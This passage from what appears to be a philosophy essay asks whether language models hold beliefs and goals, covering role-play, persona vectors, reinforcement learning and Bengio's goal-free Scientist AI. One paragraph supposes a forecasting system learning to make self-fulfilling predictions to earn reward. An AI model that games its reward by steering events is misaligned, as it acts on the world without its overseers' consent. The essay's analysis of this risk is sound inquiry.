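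The result would be stronger if we knew how many wrong moves would have fitted the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The researchers could also change the model's moves through its inner states only by altering every layer at once, so the map they read may not be what guides the moves. The experiment supports attributing a belief and a goal to the model, but less strongly than the Texas experiment supports attributing an inference.

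### Characters with goals

In all these experiments, the instructions supplied the goal. A user can also ask a model to write as a detective who wants to catch a murderer, and then as the murderer who wants to escape. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that we should think of a model as playing characters, and that we can attribute beliefs and goals to the characters without attributing them to the model.

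In one example, a model playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object, and a person asks questions about it. If the person gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If we regenerate that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start, whereas the model only played the part of such a person.

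This is a good warning against taking a model's statements about itself at face value. But an actor who plays a murderer has his own reasons for being on stage, so playing a character doesn't rule out having goals. The character's stability may also matter. If training makes the same character appear in nearly every conversation, with the same aims, it becomes harder to say that the aims belong only to a fiction. Researchers have found persona vectors, directions in a model's inner activity that correspond to character traits, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses what they mean for what, if anything, we should count as the mind.

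The training program adjusted the model's weights to predict the next token, but that does not make prediction the model's own goal. When someone uses the model, it receives no signal about whether its prediction was right and makes no correction, so it lacks even the kind of feedback that a homing torpedo has.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained only to predict are not. When a model learns to predict text, training improves each output as a response to one input. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward, and an output can be valuable because of what it makes possible later. Suppose a model plays the guessing game as the questioner and is rewarded only for naming the object. It may learn to ask "Is it alive?" because the answer helps it choose better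 questions.

His account builds on Dretske's, in which past learning explains why an inner state now controls a movement. His account gives a good reason to treat some language models differently from others, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks. It also explains how a model could have a goal that doesn't come from its current instructions. Jonas would still object that nothing can go well or badly for the model. His objection applies even to models trained with reinforcement learning, since a reward during training is only a number used to change the weights.

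### A scientist that wants nothing

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an intelligent system without goals, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to bring anything about. They were worried about what very capable systems with goals might do, but their proposal is also relevant to whether cognition requires goals.

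Scientist AI would have two main parts. One would produce theories to explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories according to their probabilities, regardless of who benefited from the answer. Suppose it considered the gardener and the butler equally likely to have killed the colonel, and the probability of muddy boots was 80 per cent if the gardener did it and 20 per cent if the butler did. If the boots were muddy, it would put the probability that the gardener was guilty at 80 per cent. It would treat the butler's claim that he was asleep as something to explain, not simply as a fact.

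One objection is that inquiry has an aim. A scientist wants to find the truth, and she has to decide which theories to consider and which experiments to do. If Scientist AI did the same, it would have at least one goal. Bengio and colleagues could reply that people would ask the questions and choose the experiments, while the system only estimated how informative each experiment would be. The aim would then belong to the people.

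That reply works for choosing experiments, but less well for difficult reasoning. If the system abandons one proof, tries another and stops when it succeeds, its behaviour shows plasticity and persistence, Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness. Its goal would be to answer a question, which is much less worrying than wanting to change the outside world. But someone who says that all thinking has a goal could still accept this example.

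Even making predictions can turn into acting. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If training rewarded accurate forecasts over a long period, the system might learn to make self-fulfilling ones, and it would then be an agent by Butlin's standard. Bengio and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

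Their paper presents a plan for a machine that isn't finished, so it can't yet show that cognition without goals is possible. Claude's answer about Dallas is a more modest example, but it already exists. The model combined information about a city, a state and a capital in a fixed series of steps. When researchers replaced Texas with California, it answered Sacramento and did not find another way back to Austin. That short calculation gives some evidence of inference and very little evidence of a goal. Someone who thinks cognition requires goals could object that the calculation is too brief to count as thinking, or that training gave its parts a function. But people also take only a moment to remember that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a heart has a function without having a goal.
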